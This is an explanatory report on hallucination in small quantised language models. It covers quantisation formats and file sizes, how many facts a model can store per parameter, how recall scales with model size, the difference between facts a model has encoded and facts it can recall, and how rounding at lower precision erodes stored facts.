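# Hallucination in small quantised language models, and what search and tool access change

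## Small models, quantisation and factual errors

A small language model is a program that generates text and is small enough to run on a laptop or phone rather than in a data centre. Many of the copies people run are quantised, which means the model's numbers are stored with fewer bits each to shrink the file. These models write fluently, but they often state falsehoods as confidently as facts, an error called hallucination. Connecting the model to a web search removes many of these errors from its answers, but it changes only the text the model reads, not the model itself. This is the basis for the claim that search masks the problem without fixing it.

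### Weights and file size

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. It takes in the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, puts them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and gives a probability to every token that could follow. The program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. The fixed numbers in the multiplications are the model's parameters, or weights. *Quantization from the ground up* (Rose, 2026) gives a one-parameter example, in which an input of 2.0 and a parameter of 0.5 produce an output of 1.0. Real models have billions of parameters, and training adjusts them until the model predicts its training text well.

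Parametric knowledge means the facts that a model can produce from its weights alone. These facts are not stored in a list separate from the weights. If a model continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", it does so because the weights made this token more probable than "Sydney".

There is no agreed line between small and large models. In late 2026, a reasonable cutoff is about 30 billion parameters, and many of the models meant for phones and ordinary laptops have fewer than 4 billion. Rose describes an 80-billion-parameter model that takes up 159.4 GB and says nobody considers it big.

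The size of a model file follows from a simple sum: the number of weights, times the bits per weight, divided by eight to give bytes. For a model with 8 billion weights this comes to 16 GB at 16 bits, 8 GB at 8 bits and 4 GB at 4 bits. Real files run slightly larger. The documentation for llama.cpp's *quantize* tool, part of a widely used open-source program for running models on ordinary computers, gives measurements for Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta:

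| Format | Nominal bits | Actual bits per weight | File size | Tokens generated per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F16 | 16 | 16.0 | 16.1 GB | 29 |
| Q8_0 | 8 | 8.5 | 8.5 GB | 51 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 4.9 | 4.9 GB | 72 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 3.2 | 3.2 GB | 80 |

Quantisation makes this model practical on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The 16-bit version does not fit, because the operating system and the conversation also need room. The 4-bit version fits easily and generates text more than twice as fast. The same documentation lists an "original size" of 32.1 GB for this model, which is what the weights would occupy at 32 bits each. The 4-bit file is about a sixth of that size, but about a third of the size of the usual 16-bit version.

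The extra fraction of a bit comes from the scales used in rounding. The quantising program divides the weights into blocks, stores one scale for each block, and replaces every weight with a small whole number. At run time, the model multiplies that number by the scale. In the simplest 4-bit format described in Kurt's *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026), 32 weights share a scale and each becomes a whole number from −8 to 7. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.34 is stored as 3 and restored as 0.30, so 0.04 is permanently lost. By a standard approximation that Kurt gives, each bit removed makes the variance of this error about four times larger. Enough of these small errors can change a prediction from the right token to a wrong one.

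### Formats, builds and defaults

A handful of names recur in the literature and on download pages.

- GPTQ quantises a model after training, and uses an estimate of how sensitive the model is to changes in its weights to keep the damage low.
- AWQ, as Qwen's documentation explains it, runs sample data through the model to find the weights that matter most, then rescales the weights to protect those during rounding.
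- GGUF is the single-file format of llama.cpp. Its K-quants group weights into super-blocks of 256 and give some parts of the model more bits than others.
- Q4_K_M is the medium variant of the 4-bit K-quant, and Q2_K is the 2-bit one, at the aggressive end of the range.

The digit in a K-quant's name only roughly indicates the bits per weight, because the name refers to a mixture of precisions across the model. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) puts Q2_K at about 2.6 bits per weight, while the Q2_K file for Llama 3.1 8B averages nearly 3.2.

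Most people who do not choose a format get Q4_K_M. Ollama, a popular application built on llama.cpp, downloads it by default for the three common models that Singh and colleagues name: Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. According to Hugging Face's documentation, Ollama also defaults to Q4_K_M when a user runs a model directly from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, if the repository has a Q4_K_M file.

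It is harder to establish how many people run these files. Singh and colleagues counted over 200,000 GGUF builds on Hugging Face and found a single Llama 3.2 page on Ollama with more than 81 million downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that, among the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, quantised ones accounted for 1.1% of downloads in 2023, 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in the first eight months of 2025. Those shares cover models of every type, including image generators and text classifiers, so the share among chat models could be quite different. Downloads are also a poor count of users. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the open-model ecosystem, notes that bots, automated software tests and repeated downloads inflate the totals, particularly for small models. An internet-wide scan found 155,423 running copies of Ollama that anyone could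 reach. The scan would miss copies behind a firewall, so the true number is presumably much higher.

The company that trained a model often does not make the file that people run. Longpre and colleagues describe a new layer of intermediaries who convert and repackage models. Three such groups accounted for over 22% of downloads of recently created models. The term "build" is therefore used here for one downloadable quantised file of a model, made by a particular provider at a particular precision. Singh and colleagues know of no standard model card (the page on which a developer reports test scores) that gives results for the quantised builds alongside those for the original.

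Two builds of the same model with the same label, such as "3-bit", can perform very differently. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, ran 305 builds from Ollama's official library on short programming tasks and found seven that barely worked or did not work at all. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with at most 4 billion parameters, and they streamed text at normal speed instead of crashing. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights and got identical numbers, so the files had not been corrupted. The plain quantisation recipe was at fault, at least for one 3-billion-parameter model. Adding an importance matrix, a record of which weights are most active on a sample text, raised that model's score from zero to between 76 and 113 of 164 tasks at three of its four failing precisions. These tests measured coding ability, so they are not direct evidence about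 factual accuracy.

### False about the world, or false to the document

Researchers and vendors use "hallucination" to mean either a false statement about the world or a statement that contradicts, or goes beyond, a document the user supplied. Summarisation tests measure the second kind of error, but their scores are easy to mistake for measures of the first.

The test checks whether a summary agrees with the document supplied, even if the document is wrong. If an article wrongly dates the founding of Canberra to 1923, a summary that repeats 1923 passes, while one that gives the correct year, 1913, counts as an error. Even when the article is accurate, the test gives the model every fact it needs, so it does not measure whether the model could have produced those facts from its weights.

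Intel's *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?*, a marketing article first published on the site of the company Vectara, reports results from Vectara's summarising leaderboard in the period after the leaderboard's launch in November 2023. Intel's model, with 7 billion parameters, had a "hallucination rate" of 2.8%, and OpenAI's far larger GPT-4 had one of 3%. Both models are long out of date, but on these figures a small model could summarise about as faithfully as one of the largest of its day. The leaderboard did not test whether models could recall capitals, authors or drug interactions without a document in front of them, so these results do not show that the small model could match GPT-4 at recalling facts.

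Faithfulness to a document matters once a model has search, because the search results are a supplied document. A model that is faithful to a good page will give a true answer. Faithfulness is a different ability from parametric knowledge, and a good score on one is no evidence of the other. "Hallucination" is best kept for statements that are false about the world, unless a source uses the word differently.

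### The terms of measurement

In a closed-book test, a model answers questions without search, documents or other tools, so the test measures what the model can answer from its weights alone. Each response is right, wrong or an abstention, which means declining to answer, for example with "I don't know".

The most useful definition of hallucination rate for closed-book tests is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers plus abstentions. If a model gets 40 questions out of 100 right, gets 45 wrong and abstains on 15, its hallucination rate is 45 out of 60, or 75%. A second model that gets 90 right and 10 wrong has a rate of 100%, although it gives far fewer wrong answers. The rate describes what a model does when it lacks the answer, so it should be read alongside accuracy. Models often guess in that position largely because of how developers train and score them.

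Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The confidence may be a figure the model writes out or one a researcher computes from its token probabilities. Papers on quantisation also use the word in an unrelated sense, to mean using sample text to guide the rounding, as in AWQ or an importance matrix.

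Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and lower is better. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token) ),

where p(token) is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that spread its probability evenly over seven candidates at every step, always including the right one, would have a perplexity of 7. Kurt measured 7.32 for the 16-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B on a standard sample of Wikipedia text, 7.56 for Q4_K_M and 8.96 for the smallest of three 3-bit formats. People who quantise models rely heavily on this number because it is cheap to compute. It averages over every token, though, and most tokens in a text carry no rare fact.

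### Size and quantisation as separate causes

Search does not change a model's weights, so the claim that it masks factual errors rather than fixing them is partly true by definition. The open questions are how often the errors return when the program skips the search, the search fails or the model misreads the result, and whether a repair that works only while search is running counts as a fix. It also matters which problem search is supposed to mask. A small quantised model can get a fact wrong for at least two reasons. The model may have been too small to hold the fact, or quantisation may have damaged a fact that the original could produce. People who have only run the quantised version cannot tell which happened, and the term "small quantised model" does not separate the two.

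In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) separate the effect of model size from that of quantisation more cleanly than most studies do. They tested four sizes of Qwen2.5 on 9,696 factual queries, at full precision and in several quantised versions. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 63.3% correctly at full precision and between 60.1% and 60.7% at 4 bits. The 72-billion-parameter model answered 78.3% correctly at full precision and about 76.7% at 4 bits. Moving from the larger model to the smaller one therefore lowered accuracy by 15 points, while moving to 4 bits lowered it by about three at most in these two models. However, a GPTQ version of the 14-billion-parameter model fell to 25.2%, although two other 4-bit versions of that model scored above 70%, which shows that a bad build can reduce accuracy more than a tenfold cut in size.

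Using a smaller model and quantising more heavily both save memory, so a user can do more of one and less of the other. By the calculation above, a 14-billion model at 4 bits needs about 7 GB and a 7-billion model at 16 bits needs about 14 GB. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the working 4-bit versions of the larger model recalled more facts than the smaller model did at full precision, in half the space. Current models present the same choice at lower precisions. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026) lists file sizes of 5.7 GB for Qwen3.5-9B in Q4_K_M, 9.5 GB for the same model in Q8_0, and 7.3 GB for a 2-bit build of the much larger Qwen3.8-27B. Someone with 10 GB to spare could run any of the three, but file size doesn't indicate which would state the fewest false facts.

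The evidence from Wang and colleagues covers only models with at least 7 billion parameters, which leaves out most models that run on phones. Quantisation can do much more damage at the smallest sizes. Singh and colleagues asked Granite-4.0-H-1B, which has roughly a billion parameters, to define "dirge". The 16-bit version correctly described a mournful song. The Q2_K version replied that the term "is not recognized as an official English word" and might be a misspelling of "dire". Both versions have the same training and number of parameters, so quantisation caused the error. Without the 16-bit answer for comparison, the error would have looked like an ordinary gap in a very small model's knowledge.

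## How many facts a small model can hold and recall

Storing a fact takes space in the weights, and the amount depends on how many answers were possible. Information theory measures this space in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Suppose general knowledge narrows a university's founding year to between 1500 and 2025. Picking one of those roughly 500 years takes about 9 bits, since 2⁹ is 512. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses founding years to show how facts differ from skills. A model can add two numbers that never appeared together in its training text, because one procedure covers every sum. But no procedure gives the year a particular university opened, so the model must either store those 9 bits in its weights or guess.

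### Measuring capacity with invented people

Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits a model can store by training it on biographies of invented people. This let them set how many facts the text contained and how often each one appeared, which nobody can determine exactly for a real collection of text.

Each biography gave a date of birth, a city of birth, a university, a subject, an employer and a city of work. A program drew the first five at random. The employer determined the city of work, so the city added no information to store. A date of birth, with 67,200 possibilities, takes about 16 bits, and a university, with 300, takes about 8. Those five attributes and a randomly chosen pronoun take 47.6 bits per person.

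Counting right answers would miss facts that a model had only partly learned, such as a birth date narrowed down to a few candidates. The researchers therefore worked from the model's probabilities:

R = [ N × log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N × log₂(S₀ / e^p₂) ] / P

Here R is the result in bits per parameter, N is the number of people, P the number of parameters, N₀ the number of possible names (160 million) and S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes. p₁ and p₂ are the model's losses on names and on attributes, which fall as it gives more probability to the right ones. If the model gets every attribute right with certainty, p₂ is zero and the attributes count for the full 47.6 bits per person. They count for nothing if the model spreads its probability evenly over all combinations.

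The models followed the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, their capacity peaked at just over 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Models given up to 1.8 bits of facts per parameter learned almost all of them. When each fact appeared only 100 times, peak capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

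Allen-Zhu and Li then quantised the trained models with GPTQ. The models lost practically no capacity at 8 bits per weight, but at 4 bits it fell to 0.7 bits per parameter. A 4-bit weight could in principle carry up to 4 bits of information, so the weights still had room for the facts. The researchers suggest that good 4-bit models may need quantisation during training instead of after it.

At 0.7 bits per parameter, a 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would hold 9.8 billion bits of facts, while a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits would hold 14 billion. Wang and colleagues found the reverse with working Qwen2.5 models of these two sizes. One possible reason is that the experimental models behind the 0.7 figure were filled with as many facts as they could hold, which left no spare capacity to absorb rounding errors.

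Other experiments give different figures. *How much can language models memorize?* estimates that GPT-style models can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. It distinguishes memorising a particular dataset from learning general patterns, and measures capacity on random data, which has no patterns to learn. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated this kind of test with another family of small transformers, the network design behind nearly all language models, and got only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter. The figure depends on the set-up, and 2 bits is the most useful here because it comes from facts written out in sentences.

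### The ceiling for 3 billion and 70 billion parameters

Multiplying these constants by the number of parameters gives a rough ceiling, in billions of bits:

| Condition | Bits per parameter | 3-billion model | 70-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts seen 1,000 times, 16-bit or 8-bit weights | 2 | 6 | 140 |
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 3 | 70 |
| Facts seen 1,000 times, then GPTQ at 4 bits | 0.7 | 2.1 | 49 |
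| GPT-style models with no patterns to learn | 3.6 | 10.8 | 252 |

At 2 bits per parameter, the smaller model could hold the attributes of about 126 million invented people and the larger one those of about 2.9 billion. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in a 7-billion-parameter model. By this estimate, even a model that runs on a phone could hold a good part of an encyclopedia. Lu and colleagues (2024), whom Li cites, are much less optimistic, estimating that a model would need around 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes over the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia.

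Real models fall well short of the ceiling, partly because most facts appear far fewer than 1,000 times in the training text. Clutter in that text lowers capacity further. Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training text with biographies of 100 million people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn. Capacity for the useful facts, which each appeared 100 times, fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address might identify a Wikipedia page, reduced the loss to a factor of two. Filling the same space with many repetitions of biographies of 1,000 people did not reduce capacity for the useful facts.

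Wording also matters. When every biography of a person used the same sentences, the model could reproduce the text but answer almost no questions about it, even after extra training in answering such questions. Architecture has a smaller effect. For facts seen 100 times, GPT-2's design stored up to 1.3 times as much as the Llama and Mistral designs.

The weights also have other work to do. Li writes the total number of parameters as

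N = N_fact + N_proc + N_ling,

where the three parts hold specific facts, procedural skills such as reasoning and following instructions, and language itself (grammar, vocabulary and style). This is a way of thinking about the problem and not a measurement. Li gives no percentages, so it is unclear how much of a 3-billion model is left for facts. The parts are probably not physically separate either. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed the last layer of a nearly full model, it could lose much more than that layer's proportional share of the facts.

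### How recall grows with size

To measure how much released models can recall, Li compiled 1,400 factual questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. A language model wrote most of the easy questions. Many of the harder ones come from Wikidata, or ask for a computer scientist's field and one piece of evidence, such as a paper or a co-author. A question's tier depends on which of six reference models answered it correctly. For example, a question went into tier 3 if the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 answered it correctly and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did not. Tier 7 holds the questions that all six got wrong. A model's score is its share of correct answers, averaged over the tiers, so wrong answers and abstentions both count as zero.

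Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rose almost linearly with the logarithm of size, which accounted for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 15.9 percentage points. Working back from Li's published size estimates, the line gives a score of about 32% at 3 billion parameters and 54% at 70 billion. Individual models can score around 8 points above or below the line.

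Small and large models differ most on the middle tiers. A tenfold increase in size added 27.5 points on tier 3, where models with less than a billion parameters scored close to zero and the largest open models scored up to 97%. It added only 7 points on tier 1, where nearly every model does well, and 2 points on tier 7, where nearly every model does badly. Someone who tests a small model on famous facts will therefore see little of the gap.

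Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their weights for each token. Their total size predicted the score better than their active size did, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. In controlled tests, Allen-Zhu and Li similarly found that a model using 8.8% of its parameters at a time stored only 1.3 times less knowledge per parameter than an ordinary one. A model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, should therefore recall facts more like a 30-billion model than a 3-billion one, though it also needs as much memory as the larger model.

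### Why the line is straight

Li traces the straight line to the uneven frequency of facts on the web. In a Zipf distribution, frequency is inversely proportional to rank, so the hundredth most common fact appears one-hundredth as often as the first. Models tend to learn common facts before rare ones, and a bigger model gets further down the list. If a model stores the top R facts out of M, those facts account for roughly this share of all mentions:

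share ≈ ln R / ln M

Out of a billion facts, the million most-mentioned account for about two-thirds of all mentions, and the 10 million most-mentioned account for about 78%. Storing ten times as many facts therefore covers another 11 percentage points of mentions, and the next tenfold increase adds another 11. If the number of facts a model stores grows in proportion to its number of parameters, its accuracy grows with the logarithm of its size.

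This only works if the test asks about facts in proportion to how often they are mentioned. If a test drew evenly from all billion facts, accuracy would rise in direct proportion to size. Li's test instead gives seven tiers equal weight. Where the sizes of the reference models are public, each is 4 to 15 times larger than the one before. As models grow, they master one tier after another. Averaging seven S-shaped curves spaced this way gives nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so some of the straightness comes from the test's design.

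However, tests without these tiers show a similar relationship. Li cites Kandpal and colleagues (2023), who found that accuracy on rare facts rose with the logarithm of model size within a single model family (R² = 0.98). On SimpleQA, a separate set of short factual questions, size explained 90% of the variation, though among only ten models.

Recall depends on how often the particular fact appears in the training data, which can be rare even when its subject is famous. For well-documented entities, with pages in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, the models in Li's study gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding or opening year only 47% of the time. Few of the thousands of pages that mention a famous bridge include its opening year. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) predicts recall from model size and topic frequency using a single formula.

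### New small models and old large ones

One objection to a limit based on size is that it might soon stop mattering because small models keep improving. Many recent ones match the test scores of much larger models from a few years earlier. The Densing Law holds that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months.

Li tested it on 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 by fitting

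accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(size) + β₂ × months.

If the Densing Law applied to facts, β₂ would be about 1.3 percentage points a month, or 15 points a year. The fitted value was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data do not exclude slow progress, because the upper end of the confidence interval is about 4 points a year, slightly less than a model would gain from doubling in size.

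The objection holds for other kinds of test. At a fixed size, scores rose by about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that depend heavily on reasoning. They rose by 0.6 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and by only 0.03 on SimpleQA. This fits the idea that developers have found better ways to store skills but not facts. A 3-billion-parameter model from 2026 may well beat a much larger model from 2023 at science problems, yet recall about as many obscure facts as a 2023 model its own size.

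The first version of Li's paper had serious flaws. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, two researchers reran the analysis and flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. They also found a scoring rule in the code that contradicted the paper. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that AI agents had generated the paper, code and dataset in about four days, without review, and agreed that the paper was premature. The revised version drops the rule, removes 89 questions and reports wide ranges for closed models. These problems mostly concern models of unknown size. The finding of no gain over time held in every check, including controls for vendor and model family.

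The revised scoring treats an abstention as ignorance, so if newer models abstain more often, their scores could hide a real gain in knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points below the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and declined 85% of tier 5 questions, compared with 15% for the older model. The original scoring deducted points for wrong answers, which favoured models that abstain, but it also showed no gain over time. More frequent abstention is therefore unlikely to explain the flat trend.

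### Stored facts and recalled facts

A model may store a fact in its weights but fail to produce it when asked an ordinary question, so a wrong answer does not prove that the fact is missing. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a test built to tell these cases apart. The paper uses "encoding" for whether the weights hold the fact and "recall" for whether the model produces it when asked.

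WikiProfile covers 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test whether a model has encoded this fact, the researchers give it the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and ask it to continue. A second prompt adds a direct question after the same passage. The model answers each prompt eight times without reasoning first. If more than half of the gradable answers to either prompt are correct, the fact counts as encoded.

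The recall test leaves out the passage. Two differently worded questions ask for the bassist, and two reverse questions give his name and ask for the band. The model has to pass all four for the fact to count as recalled. The researchers run this test twice, with and without letting the model write out its reasoning before it answers. They did this for 13 models, including four sizes of Google's Gemma 3:

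| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8% | 23.6% | 7.4% | 32.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |

In Calderon and colleagues' figures for Gemma 3, smaller models encode fewer facts and directly recall a smaller share of those they encode. The 1-billion-parameter model recalled 6% of the facts it had encoded, the 4-billion model 24%, the 12-billion model 37% and the 27-billion model 47%. The share of all facts that are encoded but not recalled grows at first with model size, but only because larger models encode so many more. These figures suggest that recall improves with size, although the paper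 concludes that a larger model stores more without necessarily getting better at reaching what it has stored.

The definitions widen the gap between encoding and recall, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes one of two prompts, but as recalled only if it passes all four questions, including the reverse ones. Reverse questions are harder for most models. GPT-5, for example, recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. A user who asks only for the bassist will get a right answer more often than the table suggests.

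The high encoding figures also partly reflect the use of Wikipedia, which developers are likely to feature prominently in their training text, and a test that supplies a long passage as a cue. Even the strongest models in Li's study answered only 22% to 28% of tier 7 questions, so the 98% for Gemini 3 Pro does not mean large models have stored nearly everything. Within Wikipedia, rarity affected recall more than encoding in the largest models. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% from the least visited, but it directly recalled only 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. In Gemma 3 4B, rare facts were much less likely to be encoded at all.

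### How much reasoning recovers

A model that writes out some reasoning before answering can recall facts it misses when answering directly, perhaps because it generates related details that make the correct answer more probable. With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro recovered 58% of the facts it had encoded but failed to recall directly, and GPT-5 recovered 64%. The Gemma 3 models recovered far less: 21% at 27 billion parameters, 18% at 12 billion, 11% at 4 billion and 4% at 1 billion.

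Size may not be the main reason for this difference. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were trained to reason, while Gemma 3 was only prompted to think step by step. GPT-5-mini, which was also trained to reason, encoded only 82.8% of the facts but recovered about half of those it could not recall directly. In the three larger Gemma models, reasoning raised the chance that at least one of the eight answers was correct but made the models less consistent overall. Calderon and colleagues could not separate the effect of the training from other differences between the model families, and they did not test any small open models trained to reason.

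On Li's questions, reasoning raised scores by an average of only 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models, with gains in 18 pairs. The benefit was greatest on tiers 3 and 4 and disappeared on tier 7. This is consistent with reasoning helping a model recall stored facts but not supplying missing ones.

### What "knowledge gap" means

A small model can be less accurate than a large one because it stores fewer facts or because it recalls fewer of the facts it has stored. WikiProfile gives a rough idea of how much each matters. Of the facts that Gemma 3 1B did not directly recall, about 86% were not encoded. The share was 64% for the 4-billion-parameter model, 47% for the 12-billion model and 37% for the 27-billion model. On a phone, most of the accuracy gap probably comes from facts that the model never stored. In the larger models that fit on a laptop, half or more of the gap may come from facts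 that are in the weights but that the model fails to recall when asked.

Reasoning or a more helpful prompt can only bring out facts that the weights already hold, so a fact that the model never stored has to come from further training or from text supplied with the question, such as a search result.

The distinction also matters for judging quantisation. The Q2_K version of Granite-4.0-H-1B failed to define "dirge", but that failure alone doesn't show whether rounding erased the definition or left it in the weights where an ordinary question no longer retrieves it.

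## What quantisation does to stored facts

Quantisation slightly changes almost every weight in a model, without targeting particular facts. Together, these changes shift the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. The model still recalls a fact if, before quantisation, the right answer's score led the wrong ones by more than those shifts.

### From rounding errors to wrong answers

Take a block of four weights, 0.12, −0.53, 0.31 and 0.90, and round it to 4 bits with one shared scale. A signed 4-bit number runs from −8 to 7, so a simple choice of scale is the largest weight divided by 7, or about 0.129. Each weight becomes the nearest whole number of steps of that size:

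| Original weight | Steps | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.129 | +0.009 |
| −0.53 | −4 | −0.514 | +0.016 |
| 0.31 | 2 | 0.257 | −0.053 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 0.900 | 0 |

Now suppose that these weights compute the score of the right answer to a question, and that the inputs reaching them are 1, −1, 2 and 1. The model multiplies each weight by its input and adds the results:

before rounding: 0.12 + 0.53 + 0.62 + 0.90 = 2.17

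after rounding: 0.129 + 0.514 + 0.514 + 0.900 = 2.06

The score falls by 0.11, mostly because the input doubles the error in the third weight. The scores of wrong answers come from other weights, and for simplicity they stay fixed here. If the best wrong answer scores 1.50, the right answer's lead shrinks from 0.67 to 0.56 and the model still gives it. If the best wrong answer scores 2.10, a lead of 0.07 becomes a deficit of 0.04, and the model's top choice is now false. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of the right answer falls from 52% to 49%. Quantisation can also turn a wrong answer into a right one, if the right answer was slightly behind and the errors raise its score relative to the wrong one.

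In a real model, a score depends on thousands of weights in each of dozens of layers, and many of the errors cancel out. Fewer bits mean larger steps and larger errors. At 2 bits, with the same kind of scale, this block could only use the values −1.8, −0.9, 0 and 0.9, and the score would fall by 0.37. One unusually large weight also makes the rounding coarser for the other weights in its block. If the last weight were 3.6, the 4-bit step would grow to 0.51 and the weight of 0.12 would round to zero.

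Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, found a similar pattern in real models. They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters short prompts such as "The capital of X is" and recorded the right answer's rank among all tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit GPTQ often pushed the right answer out of first place but usually left it near the top, for example in the top five. At 2 bits its rank fell into the thousands, and the model mostly produced common words such as "the".

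The researchers then tried to recover the facts that the 4-bit versions had lost. Keeping the most sensitive weights at higher precision, which raised the average precision to between 4.1 and 4.25 bits, recovered 34% to 68% of them. Amplifying the scores from the layer where the model was most certain raised the total to between 64% and 81%. In Qwen3-8B, amplification raised recovery from 40% to 80%. Because amplification adds no information about any fact, many of the lost facts were probably still in the weights, and the model had failed to recall them.

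Neither repair worked at 2 bits. Rounding only the first two of Llama's 32 layers to 2 bits, and leaving the rest at 16 bits, cut accuracy from 100% to 42% on facts that the 4-bit version still recalled. This result does not transfer directly to Q2_K files, which use more than 2 bits per weight on average.

### How quantisation methods limit the damage

GPTQ tries to preserve what a layer produces, even if that means moving some weights further from their original values. It looks for rounded weights Ŵ that keep this quantity small:

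‖WX − ŴX‖²,

where W stands for the original weights and X for inputs recorded from sample text. GPTQ rounds the weights in turn and adjusts those still to come. In the example, rounding 0.31 down leaves the score 0.106 short. GPTQ could compensate by moving −0.53 to −0.636, which rounds to −5 steps instead of −4. That weight is now less accurate, but the score comes to 2.19, only 0.02 away from the original.

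AWQ finds weights that act on large inputs, multiplies them by a factor before rounding, and divides their inputs by the same factor. Doubling the weight 0.31 to 0.62 and halving its input from 2 to 1 leaves their product unchanged. But 0.62 rounds to 5 steps, or 0.643, so the error in this part of the score falls from 0.106 to 0.023. The total is again 2.19.

K-quants make better use of the available levels. As Davidsson and Nugues (2026) explain in *K-Quantization and its Impact on Output Performance*, the format stores an offset for each block as well as a scale, so the levels need to cover only the range of the block's weights. The example block runs from −0.53 to 0.90, which gives steps of 0.095 instead of 0.129. The format also compresses the scales and offsets, and gives extra bits to the parts of the model most sensitive to rounding.

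During quantisation-aware training, the model makes its predictions with rounded weights, and training corrects the resulting mistakes. This can keep a right answer more probable than a wrong one where rounding would otherwise have reversed their order. The method needs training data and far more computing power than the others, so it is mostly an option for developers and not for the people who repackage their models.

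GPTQ and AWQ use very little calibration text. Zhou and colleagues used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens. A sample of this size can reveal which weights matter for ordinary prose, but it contains only a tiny fraction of the facts stored in a model. Neither method checks whether the model still ranks a particular correct answer above the alternatives.

### Losses at each precision

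The most detailed evidence on precision comes from Migdał, in *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly*. Migdał ran 55 builds of Qwen3.6 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, on Li's 1,400 questions. Some builds came from Unsloth and Bartowski, two well-known providers on Hugging Face, and others from llama.cpp's own tool. The original 16-bit model scored as follows:

| Tier | Example question | Correct |
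|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which strait separates Sicily from mainland Italy? | 99.5% |
| 2 | What is Saturn's second-largest moon? | 97.5% |
| 3 | Who composed the opera *Prince Igor*? | 78.5% |
| 4 | What is the highest mountain in Oceania? | 38% |
| 5 | When did the Norwegian Olympic Museum open? | 10% |
| 6 | What is a particular computer scientist's field? | 3% |
| 7 | When did a certain bridge in El Brull, Spain, open? | 4% |

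Builds with 5 bits or more, which took up over 20 GB, scored as well as the original. Migdał thinks a good 4-bit build such as Q4_K_M is probably fine and 8 bits is safe. Scores dropped at 3 bits and fell more steeply at 2 bits, with the most obscure facts disappearing first. In the two hardest tiers, the original answered only about 6 of the 200 questions in tier 6 and 8 of the 200 in tier 7, so most of the fall in the overall score must come from easier tiers.

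A build's score closely followed how far its predictions had moved from those of the original. The usual measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(token) × ln [ p(token) / q(token) ],

where p is the original model's probability for each possible next token and q is the quantised model's. The correlation between average divergence and score was −0.98. This helps explain why the losses accelerate at low precision. Because the rounding error multiplies with each bit removed, going from 3 bits to 2 does much more damage than going from 8 to 7.

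Migdał tested one model, while Wang and colleagues covered four sizes of Qwen2.5. Their test asked models to complete a statement with the right name or word, without a list of options:

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3% | 63.0–63.2% | 60.1–60.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.1% | 73.0–73.1% | 70.3%, 70.6% and 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.5% | 72.4% | 70.5–71.5% |
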